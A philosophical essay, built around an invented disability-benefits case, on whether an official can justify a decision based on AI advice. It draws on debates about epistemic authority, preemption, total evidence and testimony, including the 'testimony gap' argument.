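# Who can justify a decision when an AI system supplied the reasons

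## Giving reasons for a decision, and who may give them

People who make decisions about others often have to explain them. A doctor tells a patient why she advises surgery, a judge publishes reasons with a judgment, and an official tells a citizen why she rejected his claim. Ferreira and Monteiro (2021) pointed out in *The human-AI relationship in decision-making* that in medicine and law this duty exists whatever technology the decision-maker uses. AI systems now supply advice for many such decisions, sometimes with a written argument. Philosophers disagree about whether a human who acts on that advice can still justify the decision, and about what she would need to do so.

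The following example is invented, and it will serve throughout. A benefits officer handles an application for disability support. The rules grant support to people who cannot reliably carry out certain everyday tasks, and the file holds the applicant's form, a doctor's report and some employment records. An AI system trained on past claims processes the file and advises refusal. The officer refuses. The case has three versions:

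1. The system produces only a percentage: a 20 per cent chance that the applicant meets the conditions.
2. The system produces the percentage, and separate software then adds a list of factors, such as few hospital visits and a recent spell of part-time work.
3. The system produces a full letter of reasons, which goes through the conditions one by one and cites the doctor's report. The officer reads the letter, agrees with it and signs it.

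The applicant asks why.

### What "why" can mean

The claimant may want to know what caused the refusal. A full answer would include the old claims on which the developers trained the system, the agency's choice to buy it, and perhaps the forty other files on the officer's desk that day. He may instead want to know which consideration the officer based the decision on. Or he may be asking whether anything about his condition and the rules counts in favour of refusing him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) draws the same distinctions for human action in general: a reason may explain an action, motivate it or favour it, and one consideration need not do all three.

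A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of a decision, whether or not anyone acted on it. A motivating reason is the consideration the decision-maker acted on. The two can differ, as in the encyclopedia's example of a corrupt finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a normative reason for it, but her motivating reason is that it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company.

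The benefits officer can end up in the same position without any corruption. Suppose the doctor's report does show that the applicant manages every task the rules mention, but the officer never opened it. The report is a normative reason for the refusal, but her motivating reason was the low percentage. If she now reads the report and quotes it to the applicant, she gives him a good reason for the decision but misrepresents how she made it.

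A person can also act on a consideration that is false and so does not support the action. Othello kills Desdemona because, as he thinks, she has been unfaithful, and she has not. His false belief explains what he did, but he was deliberating about Desdemona, not about his own beliefs. Similarly, an officer might refuse an application on the ground that the applicant worked full time last spring, when the employment record belongs to another man with the same name. Her motivating reason is false, so she could explain honestly why she refused without justifying the refusal.

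Even a true and relevant consideration may not justify a decision, because other normative reasons can outweigh it. That a joke is funny is a reason to tell it, but that it will embarrass someone may be a stronger reason to keep quiet. The list of factors in the example contains only those that lowered the percentage. Part-time work may count to some extent against the claim, but the applicant may have given the job up after three weeks because of pain, and the list would leave that out.

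The bare percentage is even further from being a reason to refuse. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) gives the example of a hiring system that predicts how long employees will stay. An employer who rejects an applicant because of a low forecast applies a pattern found in a population to one person, reads the forecast as a sign of poor diligence, and then decides what to do about it. Each step needs its own support. A prediction can be correct even if the meaning someone attaches to it is poorly supported, and a well-grounded forecast can still be followed by an unlikely outcome. So the officer cannot show that her refusal was right just by showing that the system is usually accurate. She also needs an argument that gets from "people with files like this one rarely qualify" to "this man should not receive support".

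### Being justified and being able to justify

The word "justified" is also ambiguous. In *Concepts of Epistemic Justification*, William Alston (1985) distinguished being justified in a belief, a condition a person is in, from justifying the belief, something a person does. Someone who sees milk on the table is justified in believing it is there, even if she has done nothing to show it. Alston took the condition to be more basic. If people were justified only in beliefs they had argued for, justification could not be necessary for knowledge, since we know most of what we see without arguing for it. In *What Is Justified Belief?*, Alvin Goldman likewise left open whether a person with a justified belief can state a justification for it. Robert Audi drew a comparison with a small child, who may have a good character without being able to defend it against attack.

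On this view, if the system is reliable enough, the officer who has only a percentage might be justified in believing that the applicant does not qualify, but would still have almost nothing to tell the applicant.

Leite (2004), in *On Justifying and Being Justified*, disagreed. He argued that being justified ordinarily means being able to defend the belief adequately when someone asks under appropriate conditions. He began with the example of a man who insists on a surprising claim, offers reasons that plainly fail to support it, and has no reply when a listener points this out. Most people would say that the man should find better reasons or give up the claim, and that he had not been justified in believing it.

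Leite's deeper argument concerns basing, the relation between a belief and the reasons for which a person actually holds it. Alston and many others treat basing as causal. On their view, your reasons are whatever led you to the belief, and when you state them you report that history, accurately or not. Leite replied that people seldom do this. A person who is asked why she believes something normally looks at the subject again and considers what supports the belief. When she offers a consideration as her reason, she commits herself to it, and others may then hold her to it. Leite thought that in many cases there is no earlier fact about her reasons for her to report.

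On the causal account, the letter's reasons are the officer's own only if they helped lead her to refuse. On Leite's account, an officer who reads the letter with an open mind and sincerely takes its reasons as her own may thereby make them hers, even though she wrote none of it. It is harder to see how his account would help an officer who had already refused because of the percentage and signed the letter afterwards, since there was already a fact about what her reason was.

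Both philosophers were writing about belief, and Leite's "ordinarily" leaves room for exceptions. For decisions about other people, being able to justify the decision seems to matter whichever philosopher is right. An applicant needs reasons he can check and contest, and he doesn't get them from an officer who is justified but can't explain why.

"Justifier" also has two uses. Epistemologists use it for the thing that supports a belief. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification*, a friend back from the park tells you that a flock of Canada geese has landed there, and the friend's testimony is the justifier of your belief. Here the word always means the person or body that gives a justification, so it refers to the officer or her agency and never to the doctor's report. Researchers on explainable AI, the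 field that tries to make AI outputs intelligible to people, also differ in how they use "justification". Ferreira and Monteiro found that some treat it as another word for explanation. Others use "explanation" for the system's internal workings, such as its processing of the pixels in an X-ray, and "justification" for outside information that supports the result, such as the patient's history.

### Knowing better and answering for the decision

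Someone has epistemic authority for you on a subject when they are better placed than you to be right about it, so that you have reason to believe what they tell you. Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, added some limits. The advantage has to be substantial. If one person is right 80 per cent of the time and another 78 per cent, we would not normally call the first an authority for the second. The authority is also limited to a particular subject, and it can lapse, as when a previously sensible doctor tells you to take 4,000 pills. People can also believe that a source is better placed when it isn't. An agency that has never compared its AI system with its own officers may believe that the system is better placed than they are, but it has not established this.

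Whether an AI system can have epistemic authority is disputed. Jäger accepted that we speak of theories and instruments as having authority, but he thought the authority of people was more fundamental, because people produce the theories and instruments. *Experts or Authorities?* makes the stronger claim that AI systems cannot have genuine expertise, because expertise involves understanding and they have none. Part of the disagreement is about what "authority" and "expertise" mean. If they require only being better placed to be right, a system might have both without understanding anything.

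The term "justificatory authority" has no settled use in philosophy or law. Here it means the standing to give reasons that then count as the reasons for a decision, together with the duty to answer for them.

In a courtroom, different people can hold the two kinds of authority. Suppose a spinal surgeon testifies that the claimant's injury could not have come from the fall he describes. She has more epistemic authority on that question than anyone else in the room, but no power to decide the case. If she tells the claimant afterwards why he lost, she is giving her opinion of the judge's decision. The judge may be unable to read a scan but has the power to decide, and the reasons in the judgment are the court's reasons, open to appeal as such.

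People often hold a position because of what they know. Jäger's example is the head of a fire department, who has the power to give orders in view of her superior knowledge of fires. The city appointed her for that knowledge, but the knowledge alone did not put her in command. A retired chief in the crowd who knows even more cannot order anyone into the building. Kenneth Himma objects to inferring a right to command from superior knowledge in the title of his 2007 article on the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, *Just 'Cause You're Smarter than Me Doesn't Give You a Right*. The benefits system may resemble the surgeon. If its record on such claims is much better than the officer's, she has reason to believe its output, but that does not mean the system can answer the applicant.

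### What the standing to give reasons might require

The officer might need up to three things before the reasons she gives count as the reasons for the refusal. Much of the disagreement is about which of them are necessary.

One requirement is access to the reasons, meaning that the officer knows them and can state them. If she has only a percentage, she can report that number and perhaps the system's past accuracy. The list of factors gives her more to pass on, though it is only loosely related to the percentage. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) describes a common way of making such lists, in which software fits a simple model to the complex system's behaviour around a single case and reports the simple model's weights. Weights that fit one rejected borrower would not fit the next. The letter gives the officer a complete argument, but how well she can judge it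 is an open question.

The officer may also need to have decided for those reasons, so that they are her motivating reasons as well as good ones. In an example from Alston, a host does what he has every reason to think will make his guest feel welcome, and it does, but he was only amusing himself and would have done the same had it made the guest miserable. We might call him irresponsible even though he did everything a good host would do. An officer who refuses on the percentage and then sends out the list is open to a similar complaint. But suppose she retires and a successor defends the refusal at an appeal hearing. The successor did not make the decision, yet few people would think that disqualifies her from defending it.

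The remaining candidate is the standing to speak for the decision. The applicant's neighbour could read him the letter, and might explain it better than the officer would, but the neighbour's explanation would not be the agency's answer. The officer's standing comes from her post, so she has it whether the system gives her a percentage, a list or a letter. Statutes and courts often settle who holds such standing and what that person must disclose. Some theorists would look beyond the post to the public in whose name the officer acts. According to the *Public Conception of Political Authority*, a political authority's decisions should cohere as far as possible with its citizens' perspectives, so that the decisions count as the citizens' own and the citizens bear responsibility for them.

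### Relying on others before AI

Long before there was an AI system, the officer relied on the doctor's report. She did not examine the applicant, and she would have understood little of the examination if she had watched it. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argued that most of what anyone believes depends on other people in this way. He believed that smoking causes lung cancer and that relativity physics is correct, but he had the evidence for neither. After struggling unsuccessfully with freshman calculus, he suspected that he could never acquire the evidence for relativity, however long he tried.

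Hardwig argued that a person can rationally believe something without having the evidence for it. Suppose A has good reasons to believe something, and B lacks them but has good reasons to believe that A has them, for instance because A has carried out the necessary inquiry. Then B's belief is rational too, even if B has not done the inquiry, is not competent to do it, cannot assess A's evidence and may not even understand it. Otherwise, a very large share of the beliefs in any complex culture would be irrational, and the share would grow as the culture learned more. Hardwig concluded that a person who tried to think everything through for herself would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs, so being rational sometimes means refusing to do so.

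Hardwig also thought that B's good reasons are not evidence for what B believes. They show only that A knows what she is talking about, and the case for the belief gets no stronger when B hears about it. Almassi rejected this in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* (2007), arguing that good reason to believe that an expert has good reason is itself evidence. On Almassi's view, the officer can cite the doctor's word as evidence about the applicant's condition, whereas on Hardwig's she can only point to the doctor.

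Either way, the officer's dependence on somebody else's judgement is nothing new, and it cannot alone disqualify her. But Hardwig was asking when a belief is rational, and an officer can rationally believe that the applicant does not qualify without being able to tell him why. Hardwig also insisted that a chain of appeals to authority must end with someone who has the evidence. The doctor has it because she examined the applicant, and the officer can phone her. When the advice comes from an AI system, it's less clear who that person would be. The developers may have good evidence about how the system performs, but they have never looked at this file. The system has processed the file, but philosophers dispute whether it has reasons in the sense Hardwig needed.

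### Six views

1. The officer may defer: if the system judges such claims better than she does, she is entitled to put its judgement in place of her own.
2. Only someone who can answer for a claim can offer it as a reason, so the system's output needs a person who takes responsibility for it.
3. The system is an instrument, like a blood test, and the officer justifies the refusal by showing that the instrument is reliable for cases of this sort.
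4. The officer has to understand the reasons and actually decide on them, and a signature under a letter she could not have defended is not enough.
5. Good reasons justify the refusal whoever or whatever finds them, and how the officer came to refuse is a separate matter.
6. The reasons belong to the office or the institution, which gives them through the people it appoints and answers for them itself.

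## First view: the human may defer to a better judge

The argument for letting the officer defer began in legal and political philosophy. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz argued that an authority is normally legitimate over someone if she will comply better with the reasons that already apply to her by following its directives than by working out for herself what those reasons require. In one of his examples, two people take a dispute to an arbitrator. The arbitrator has to decide on the merits, but they should then act on his decision and not on their own views, because otherwise there was little point in going to him. Raz called the arbitrator's decision a preemptive reason because it replaces the reasons on either side instead of being weighed with them.

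Linda Zagzebski extended the idea from action to belief in *Epistemic Authority* (2012). As Jäger sets out her account, you should treat other people as authorities if you conscientiously judge that you are more likely to reach the truth by believing what they believe than by working it out yourself. The fact that they believe something then becomes your reason for believing it and replaces your other reasons. You need not ignore those other reasons, but they no longer support your belief. So if the benefits system is the better judge of disability claims and its output is that the applicant does not qualify, the officer should base her belief on that output instead of her own reading of the file.

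Jäger finds two demands in this. The officer must adopt the authority's belief, with the same degree of confidence, and she must stop using her own reasons as grounds for it. She could meet the first demand without the second, for instance by refusing both because the system advised it and because the doctor's report looked thin to her. Critics of preemption mostly object to the second demand.

### The track-record argument

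Zagzebski's main argument for preemption goes back to Raz:

1. On questions of a certain type, the authority is right more often than you are.
2. If you adopt its answer every time, you will be right as often as it is.
3. If you weigh its answer against your own reasons, you will sometimes end up with a different answer.
4. In those cases the authority is more likely to be right than you are, so you lose more correct answers than you gain.
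5. You therefore reach the authority's level only if its judgement replaces yours altogether.

Suppose, for illustration, that the system is right about 90 per cent of claims and the officer about 80 per cent. Each applicant is equally likely to qualify or not, and the errors are independent, so the officer is no more likely than usual to be wrong when the system is wrong. In 100 claims, on average, both will be right on 72 and both wrong on 2. They will disagree on the other 26, and the system will be right on 18 of those, or 69 per cent. An officer who always defers to the system gets 90 claims right. One who always follows their own judgment gets 80, and one who tosses a coin whenever the two disagree gets about 85.

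The fourth step fails if the officer has some way of telling the 8 claims from the 18. Suppose a specialist's letter arrives after the system has processed the file, and such letters are 20 times likelier to arrive when the system is wrong than when it is right. The odds that the system was right were 9 to 1 before the letter and are 9 to 20 after it, a chance of 31 per cent. If the officer had already concluded from the file that the applicant qualifies, and she counts that conclusion too, the starting odds are only 18 to 8 and the system's chance of being right falls to about 10 per cent. In either case she should not follow the system, even though its overall record has not changed.

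It also matters which questions count as the same type. The officer's 80 per cent is an average. If she used to be a psychiatric nurse, she might be right about 95 per cent of claims involving mental illness while the system stays at 90. She would then be right in about two thirds of their disagreements on those claims, and by the track-record argument she should trust herself. But somebody would need to have checked her record, because feeling sure is not enough. In *Preemptive Authority*, Grundmann cites psychological studies by Justin Kruger and David Dunning in which incompetent people were largely unaware of their incompetence, and he warns that such people will tend to find expert opinions absurd.

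### Whether a machine can be the better judge

Raz and Zagzebski were thinking of people as authorities, and so is Jäger. For him, someone is a recognised epistemic authority for you on a subject if you correctly believe that she is able and prepared to help you reach your epistemic goals in that subject, and she has this ability because she is in a substantially better epistemic position than you. Because the belief must be true, a charlatan with a devoted following is not an authority in this sense. Jäger also ties authority to a particular good, such as true belief or understanding, so a source may be an authority for you about which claims succeed without helping you understand why.

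It is odd to describe software as "prepared to help". Some also argue, more generally, that AI systems cannot be authorities, because an authority knows or understands far more than a novice does, and a language model has no beliefs and so knows nothing. Rico Hauswald discussed this argument in *Artificial Epistemic Authorities* (2025) and proposed changing the concept of authority. On his functional account, something is an authority because it is better placed to provide people with reliable knowledge, and a system without beliefs can do that.

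Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, takes the same side. He notes that some systems already give advice as human experts do, that they outperform people at some narrow tasks, and that users often cannot follow how they reach a result, just as patients often cannot follow their doctors. He finds it very intuitive that AI systems already serve as authorities, and he counts this against any account that requires an authority to have beliefs. That inference seems too quick, because people can treat something as an authority when it is not one, which is why Jäger's definition requires the person's belief about the authority to be true. Lange expects few current systems to meet the conditions easily, because they would have to show sustained accuracy in their domain and give users a way to notice when something has gone wrong.

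Another complaint about Hauswald's revision is that it achieves little. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a Virginia Tech thesis, proposes leaving the concepts alone and modelling AI systems as if they were human testifiers, while remembering that this is only a model. The officer could then reason about the system as she would about a colleague with a good record, without having to settle whether it believes anything.

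In *Experts or Authorities?*, Ferrario, Facchini and Termine reject the claim that high predictive accuracy makes an AI system an expert that people ought to follow. They argue that AI systems lack the understanding an expert needs, drawing on virtue epistemology, which explains knowledge through the knower's intellectual abilities and character. They add that AI systems do not display the necessary abilities either. They would rather look for expertise in a human and a system working together. According to the Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine's *New Publication* notice about the article, they grant AI systems at most a weak authority in certain contexts.

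The track-record argument, however, depends only on the two success rates, so it applies whether the system is an expert or an instrument. Understanding may still matter indirectly. Someone who understands why part-time work counts against a disability claim can also see when it doesn't, for example when the applicant worked from his bed. If the system lacks that ability, its 90 per cent success rate may hold for ordinary claims but fall sharply for unusual ones. That would be a reason to defer only on ordinary claims, where the officer could still do better by following the system.

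Preemptionists usually say that the officer *should* defer, not just that she *may*. In *Making sense of epistemic authority*, Jarczewski (2025) questions whether an expert's opinion can create a duty to believe, and asks what duties towards better-placed people would remain without preemption. Permission would be enough for the officer, because she wants to know whether she did anything wrong by relying on the system.

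Lange calls the stronger claim AI preemptionism: a user should treat the output of a recognised artificial authority, within its domain, as a reason that replaces her own reasons for and against a proposition. He grants that this view has some appeal, since a system doesn't get tired and has no career to protect. Its answers can also be easier to reproduce than a person's. But Lange cites a 2023 finding by Pezeshkpour and Hruschka that the language models of the time changed their answers to multiple-choice questions when the options were reordered.

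### What deference may cost

The specialist's letter illustrates a general problem. A layperson may have good reasons that the authority never considered. Jäger retells a story from the logician Joseph Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot had to plan a long flight. After careful calculations, he chose to pass a certain point at 9,500 feet. His instructor, who knew the route by heart, called this nonsense, told him to fly at 5,500 feet by another route, and took off without explaining. Bocheński followed him. He may well have been right to, but he couldn't know whether the instructor had considered his calculations. Lange thinks the danger is greater with AI. Because a system succeeds so often and its workings are hidden, users may assume that it has already accounted for everything they know. Experiments would be needed to show whether people do assume this.

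Jennifer Lackey raises another objection, about people who grew up among bad authorities. Someone raised by white supremacists will conscientiously judge that the group's leaders are the best guides to the truth. If the leaders' word then replaces all her other reasons, she has nothing left with which to correct them. Jäger replies that such leaders are not authorities on his definition, since they are not better placed to be right, but he admits that this does not help people pick the right ones. Lange worries that AI systems will entrench mistakes and make them harder to notice, because the systems influence what their users see and don't hesitate or express doubt as a struggling human expert might. This worry applies more to the bare percentage than to the letter of reasons, because an officer who doesn't know how the system works can still notice when a letter contradicts itself or misquotes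 the doctor's report.

Preemption may also deprive the officer of good grounds of her own. If she has read the doctor's report correctly and it does count against the claim, preemption requires her to stop basing her belief on it. Jäger calls this unhinging a proper basis and thinks it looks like a step backwards. People may not even be psychologically able to stop using a reason they still regard as good. Lange adds that a human expert can usually supply other reasons to replace the ones given up, but an opaque system may supply none. The officer would then have only a number in place of grounds she understood.

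The problem is easiest to see when the two agree, a case Jäger had already raised against Zagzebski in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015). With the figures above, the officer and the system agree on 74 claims out of 100 and are right about 72 of those, or 97 per cent. So when the officer independently reaches the same answer, she has reason to be more confident than the system's 90 per cent alone would justify. Katherine Dormandy made the point in terms of probability. If *a* is the fact that an authority believes *p*, and *r* is a further reason for *p*, then *p* is more probable given both than given *a* alone. Dormandy requires the two reasons to be consistent and logically independent, and neither may make the other less likely. Strictly, *r* must also still bear on *p* once you know *a*. A preemptionist will deny that it does, arguing that the authority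 has already taken *r* into account.

In *Epistemic Authority, Epistemic Preemption, and the Intellectual Virtues* (2016), Sarah Wright objected that political and epistemic authority are too different for Raz's argument to carry over, and that preempting one's own reasons is a form of closed-mindedness towards oneself. But doing so may not always be a vice. An officer who knows that she is easily swayed by a well-written application might show good judgement by distrusting her own impressions.

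### Preemption with exceptions

Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann have tried to defend preemption against these objections by explaining it through defeaters. A defeater is a fact that removes or weakens the support a reason gives. In an example from Grundmann, Fred sees some widgets that look red, and a trustworthy colleague tells him that they are under red light. The widgets still look red to him, but he can no longer use this as evidence of their colour, however often he looks again. They may still be red, since the colleague has not shown that they are some other colour.

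Constantin and Grundmann think an authority's judgement affects a layperson's own assessment in the same way. They call the defeater source-sensitive because it counts against believing something on one particular basis but not on others. In the benefits case, the officer knows that the system has processed the same file and is better at evaluating such files. If she adds her own reading to its output, she will end up at least slightly more or less confident than the output warrants. Since she regards the system's evaluation as better than hers, she should expect this shift to be a mistake. She may be counting the same evidence twice or giving it the wrong weight. She therefore cannot rationally use her own reading of the file.

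Unlike the track-record argument, this argument applies only to evidence that the authority has considered. Grundmann says that preemption holds only if the layperson has no reason to think that she has relevant evidence the expert lacks, that the expert is relying on considerations from outside the field, or that the evidence permits more than one rational answer. The last condition could matter a good deal for benefits claims, because two careful people might rationally apply a rule about carrying out tasks "reliably" in different ways to the same doctor's report.

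Preemption also covers only reasons within the expert's domain, which Grundmann defines by the methods the expert is better at using. Laypeople may still rely on dissent among other experts, on logic and on what they know from other fields. If a physician concludes from a brain scan that you are not in pain when you feel terrible pain, you may go by what you feel, because the physician has no access to it. An applicant could likewise go by what he feels if a system predicts from his employment record that he can stand for an hour.

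With these exceptions, the preemptionist can answer the lost-evidence objection well, because the officer may use the specialist's letter. The answer to Lackey is weaker. Grundmann discusses the doctor who prescribes 4,000 pills, and says that most patients could reject the prescription because they would have heard of others like it if other doctors gave them. But he concedes that a patient in an isolated community, with no access to other medical opinion, might have no reason to reject it. A benefits agency could come to resemble that community if every office used the same system and nobody assessed claims by hand any more.

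He also concedes that when the evidence that someone is an expert is weak, her judgement defeats your own reasons only in part. An officer whose only evidence is the supplier's sales figures would still be entitled to use her own reading of the file. Even good evidence of general expertise may not be enough. *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* (2025) assumes a preemptionist account and argues that whether someone has authority on a particular question depends on how well founded her belief about that question is. A record of 90 per cent is evidence about claims in general, and the officer has to rely on it without being able to check whether the output on this claim is well founded.

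### Lange's total evidence view

Lange still rejects preemption and prefers a total evidence view, on which an authority's judgement is one weighty reason to be combined with your own. In the procedure he bases on this view, the user defers unless any of four conditions holds, in which case she withholds or revisits her deference. These conditions look similar to what Grundmann allows.

| Lange: withhold or revisit deference if | Grundmann's nearest exception | Benefits example |
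|---|---|---|
| The question lies outside the system's validated domain | Experts preempt reasons only within their domain | A rare illness that was absent from past claims |
| There are signs of bias or recurring errors | Independent evidence of error still counts | Letters of reasons that keep contradicting themselves |
| A comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees | Dissent among experts still counts | The agency's medical adviser supports the claim |
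| The user has reasons that the system plausibly did not consider | Preemption does not reach unshared evidence | The specialist's letter |

The two procedures lead to the same decision in the most common case, where the officer has read the file the system processed and disagrees with its output, and none of the four conditions applies. Grundmann would have her give her own reading no weight, and Lange would have her defer, so she follows the system either way. Lange argues that his account keeps human experts in practice and gives them a reason to oversee the system, because they have to watch for the four conditions. But a preemptionist of Grundmann's kind has to watch for nearly the same things, so Grundmann's account shares these benefits.

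The two views do differ about how confident the officer should be. A strict preemptionist who follows the system against her own reading of the file should be 90 per cent sure that the applicant doesn't qualify. An officer who counts both her own judgement and the system's should be 69 per cent sure, and might want a second medical opinion before refusing anyone support.

The two approaches can also give different answers when new evidence turns up. A weaker letter might be only six times as likely to arrive if the system is wrong as if it is right. On Grundmann's account, the officer's earlier reading of the file is preempted but the letter is not, so the odds go from 9 to 1 down to 9 to 6. The system is still 60 per cent likely to be right, and she should follow it. If her earlier reading counts too, the odds start at 18 to 8, the system's chance of being right falls to 27 per cent, and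 she should overrule it. With these figures, the two approaches give different answers for any fact that is between 2.25 and 9 times as likely if the system is wrong. Lange does not prescribe this calculation, and the gap between the approaches would narrow if the officer and the system tended to make the same mistakes, as they might when both rely on one misleading doctor's report.

There is some reason to side with Lange about this middle range. In *The Weaknesses of Weak Preemptionism* (2021), Hauswald objected that some qualified versions of preemption cannot explain how a layperson could rationally keep disagreeing with an authority. He thought that others can, but that some of these neglect how far justification is holistic, meaning that a reason's force depends on the other things a person believes. The specialist's letter may say only that the applicant's condition varies from day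 to day. That matters if the officer knows from the doctor's report that the doctor examined him on a good day. If she may use the letter but not her own reading of the report, she can't tell what the letter is worth. However, Hexsel's *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior* defends a restricted form of preemption, on which a layperson may rationally disagree with an authority only in a limited range of cases.

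### What the officer can tell the applicant

Suppose the officer was right to defer and is justified in believing that the applicant does not qualify. The applicant asks why she refused him. If she had only the percentage, then under preemption her only honest answer is that a system with a better record than hers put his chances at 20 per cent. He could question the system's record or send in new evidence, but he couldn't dispute her view of his abilities, because she hasn't formed one.

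If she deferred to the percentage, the factors on the list were not her reasons for the decision, so she can pass them on only as information about the system, though they might still be useful to him. If he sees the part-time job on the list and tells her how soon he had to give it up, she knows something the system doesn't, which ends deference on either account.

On a strict preemptionist view, the system's judgement replaces the officer's own assessment of the evidence in the file, which makes the letter of reasons hard to sign. The officer has read the letter and agrees with it, but her agreement is her own assessment. She may believe the letter's conclusion, but she can't honestly sign it as a statement of why she refused. Grundmann, however, thinks a layperson should follow the expert first and then practise the expert's reasoning without relying on it. Once she regularly reaches the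 expert's answers by herself, she has become an expert and can base her judgements on her own understanding. An officer who had reached that point could sign the letter, but she would no longer be deferring.

On a total evidence view, she would not have to wait so long. From the start, her grounds can include whatever she finds convincing in the letter and the fact that a more accurate system reached the same result. She could give the applicant both reasons, and he could contest either.

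## Second view: only someone who can answer for a claim can offer it as a reason

If the officer tells the applicant that a system with a better record than hers also recommended refusal, he may ask what it based that on, and whether it took into account that he had given up the part-time job. If a doctor had given the advice, the officer could ask the doctor these questions, and the doctor would have to defend the advice or withdraw it. On the second view, a statement can serve as a reason for a decision only if somebody can answer for it in this way. The view comes from the philosophy of testimony, which asks why we are entitled to believe what other people tell us.

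### Three accounts of testimony

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* compares hearing that your team won last night from a stranger with hearing it from a friend you know to be a reliable sports reporter. Reductionists think you may believe a speaker only if you have positive reasons, not themselves based on testimony, to think she is reliable. You have such reasons for your friend. They are harder to find for a passer-by in a foreign country who tells you that your hotel is three blocks away, although it seems reasonable to believe her.

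Non-reductionists think you may believe what people tell you unless you have reason to doubt it. Thomas Reid, in the eighteenth century, compared testimony with perception and suggested that people are naturally disposed to tell the truth and to believe what they hear. Critics reply that the non-reductionist view would allow you to believe an anonymous blogger. If the permission to believe people rests on human nature, it doesn't extend to AI systems without further argument.

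Both accounts treat the speaker as a source of information. Moran (2005), in *Getting told and being believed*, argued that a speaker who tells you something also takes responsibility for its truth, and that this makes her words a reason for you to believe it. Hinchman developed a similar view in *Telling as inviting to trust* (2005). A speaker who invites you to trust her takes on responsibility for the belief you form, whereas you keep that responsibility if she only gives you evidence. Philosophers call this the assurance view. Its defenders deny that an assurance is evidence, because you can only give an assurance deliberately, whereas you can leave evidence by accident. Your fingerprint in an ice cream shop, for example, is evidence that you were there whether or not you meant to leave it.

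Jennifer Lackey objected that the assurance seems to make no difference to how well supported the belief is. Suppose your friend tells you that the ice cream shop is open, and Evelyn overhears. Your friend assured only you, but if you and Evelyn know the same things about your friend, her belief seems as well supported as yours. An assurance from a respectable source can also be worthless. In *Assurance views of testimony*, Nickel gives the case of Diederik Stapel, a Dutch social psychologist and dean whose colleagues believed what he told them about his studies. He was highly trained and had a reputation to defend, but he had based much of his work on fraudulent data. His colleagues could blame him when the fraud came out, but that didn't make their earlier beliefs true.

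### Referring a challenge to the speaker

In this literature, "deferral" means meeting a challenge to a belief by referring the challenger to the person who told you. This is narrower than deferring to a better judge. In Nickel's example, Frost tells him that Shakespeare's diaries are not in the library, and Macy asks Nickel to prove it. Instead of searching the catalogue, Nickel can reply that Frost told him, and Frost must then defend the claim. If Frost can't, people may criticise him for speaking without enough evidence. If Frost heard it from somebody else, the challenge may pass to that person.

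Benjamin McMyler thinks deferral shows that testimony is not ordinary evidence. If Frost's words were only evidence, Nickel would be responsible for what he concluded from them, and it would be hard to explain why he may send Macy to Frost. McMyler explains this by saying that Frost took responsibility towards a particular person, who recognised that he was doing so. On this account, an eavesdropper has no right to pass challenges on to Frost. Krista Lawlor disagrees, but experiments by John Turri give some support to the idea that people do not ordinarily grant eavesdroppers this right. Nickel suggests that privacy may explain this, since it is intrusive to demand that someone justify a remark she made to somebody else.

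Sanford Goldberg connects deferral with the norms of assertion, such as the norm that you should assert only what you know or have sufficient reason to believe. According to Nickel, Goldberg and Paul Faulkner both argue that a speaker who knows that others may ask for her reasons will try to say only what she can support. This makes her more reliable, and a hearer who understands the situation has an extra reason to believe her.

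Deferral works differently when the source is a machine. *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony* (Freiman, 2024) cites Goldberg's observation that when a computer gives false information, we blame the programmer or our own use of the program, not the computer. The applicant could type his objection into the benefits system and get a fluent reply, but that would be another output that someone would have to answer for. The prospect of complaints may still make the developers more careful, so Goldberg's mechanism could work indirectly. But the developers would be taking care over the system as a whole, whereas Frost can reconsider a particular claim before he makes it.

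### Brandom on what an assertion is

The American philosopher Robert Brandom offers a more general reason for connecting statements with responsibility, and *The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow and Flenady, 2025) builds its argument on his account. According to Brandom, when you assert something, you commit yourself to it, to whatever follows from it, and to defending it with reasons if someone challenges you. If you say that an object is made entirely of copper, you ought to accept that it conducts electricity and deny that it is made of aluminium. Knowing what "copper" means is largely a matter of knowing such consequences. Brandom mentions a two-year-old who walks into a room and confidently announces that the house is on fire, but doesn't try to grab his favourite toy and leave. The child can't really mean it, because he doesn't understand what would follow if it were true.

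Being entitled to a claim takes more than committing yourself to it. It also depends on other people, who keep track of what each speaker has committed herself to and whether she has backed it up. Brandom compares this with being good at chess. You can think you are a good player, but whether you are one depends on the judgement of the players you yourself regard as good.

He then imagines a parrot trained to squawk "That is red" reliably whenever it sees something red. A listener can infer from the squawk that something red is in front of the parrot, as she could from a photocell. But Brandom thinks the parrot is at most a measuring instrument, which labels things as red without describing them. The listener reasons from the fact that it squawked and from what she knows about when it squawks. If a person says that the thing is red, she can use what the person said as a premise and hold them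 to its consequences, for instance that the thing isn't green.

On this view, the officer in the benefits case may reason from the fact that the system produced "20 per cent" for this file. But she can use "this man does not qualify" as a premise on someone's word only if a person has asserted it.

### The testimony gap

Sparrow and Flenady think AI outputs are like the parrot's squawks. Their argument can be set out in six steps:

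1. To assert a claim is to act, and the speaker becomes responsible for justifying it.
2. Only a being that can be morally responsible can therefore assert anything.
3. Machines cannot be morally responsible for their outputs.
4. Machines therefore cannot assert claims or give testimony.
5. Taken by itself, an output that nobody has asserted gives no one a reason to believe or do anything.
6. An output can therefore justify a belief or action only if one or more people accept responsibility for it.

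Sparrow and Flenady call accepting that responsibility "vouching". They named the testimony gap after the "responsibility gap", an older worry that nobody may be responsible for the harm an autonomous machine does. They think people overlook the testimony gap because somebody has almost always vouched for a machine before the rest of us use it, so we think we are relying on the machine when we are relying on that person.

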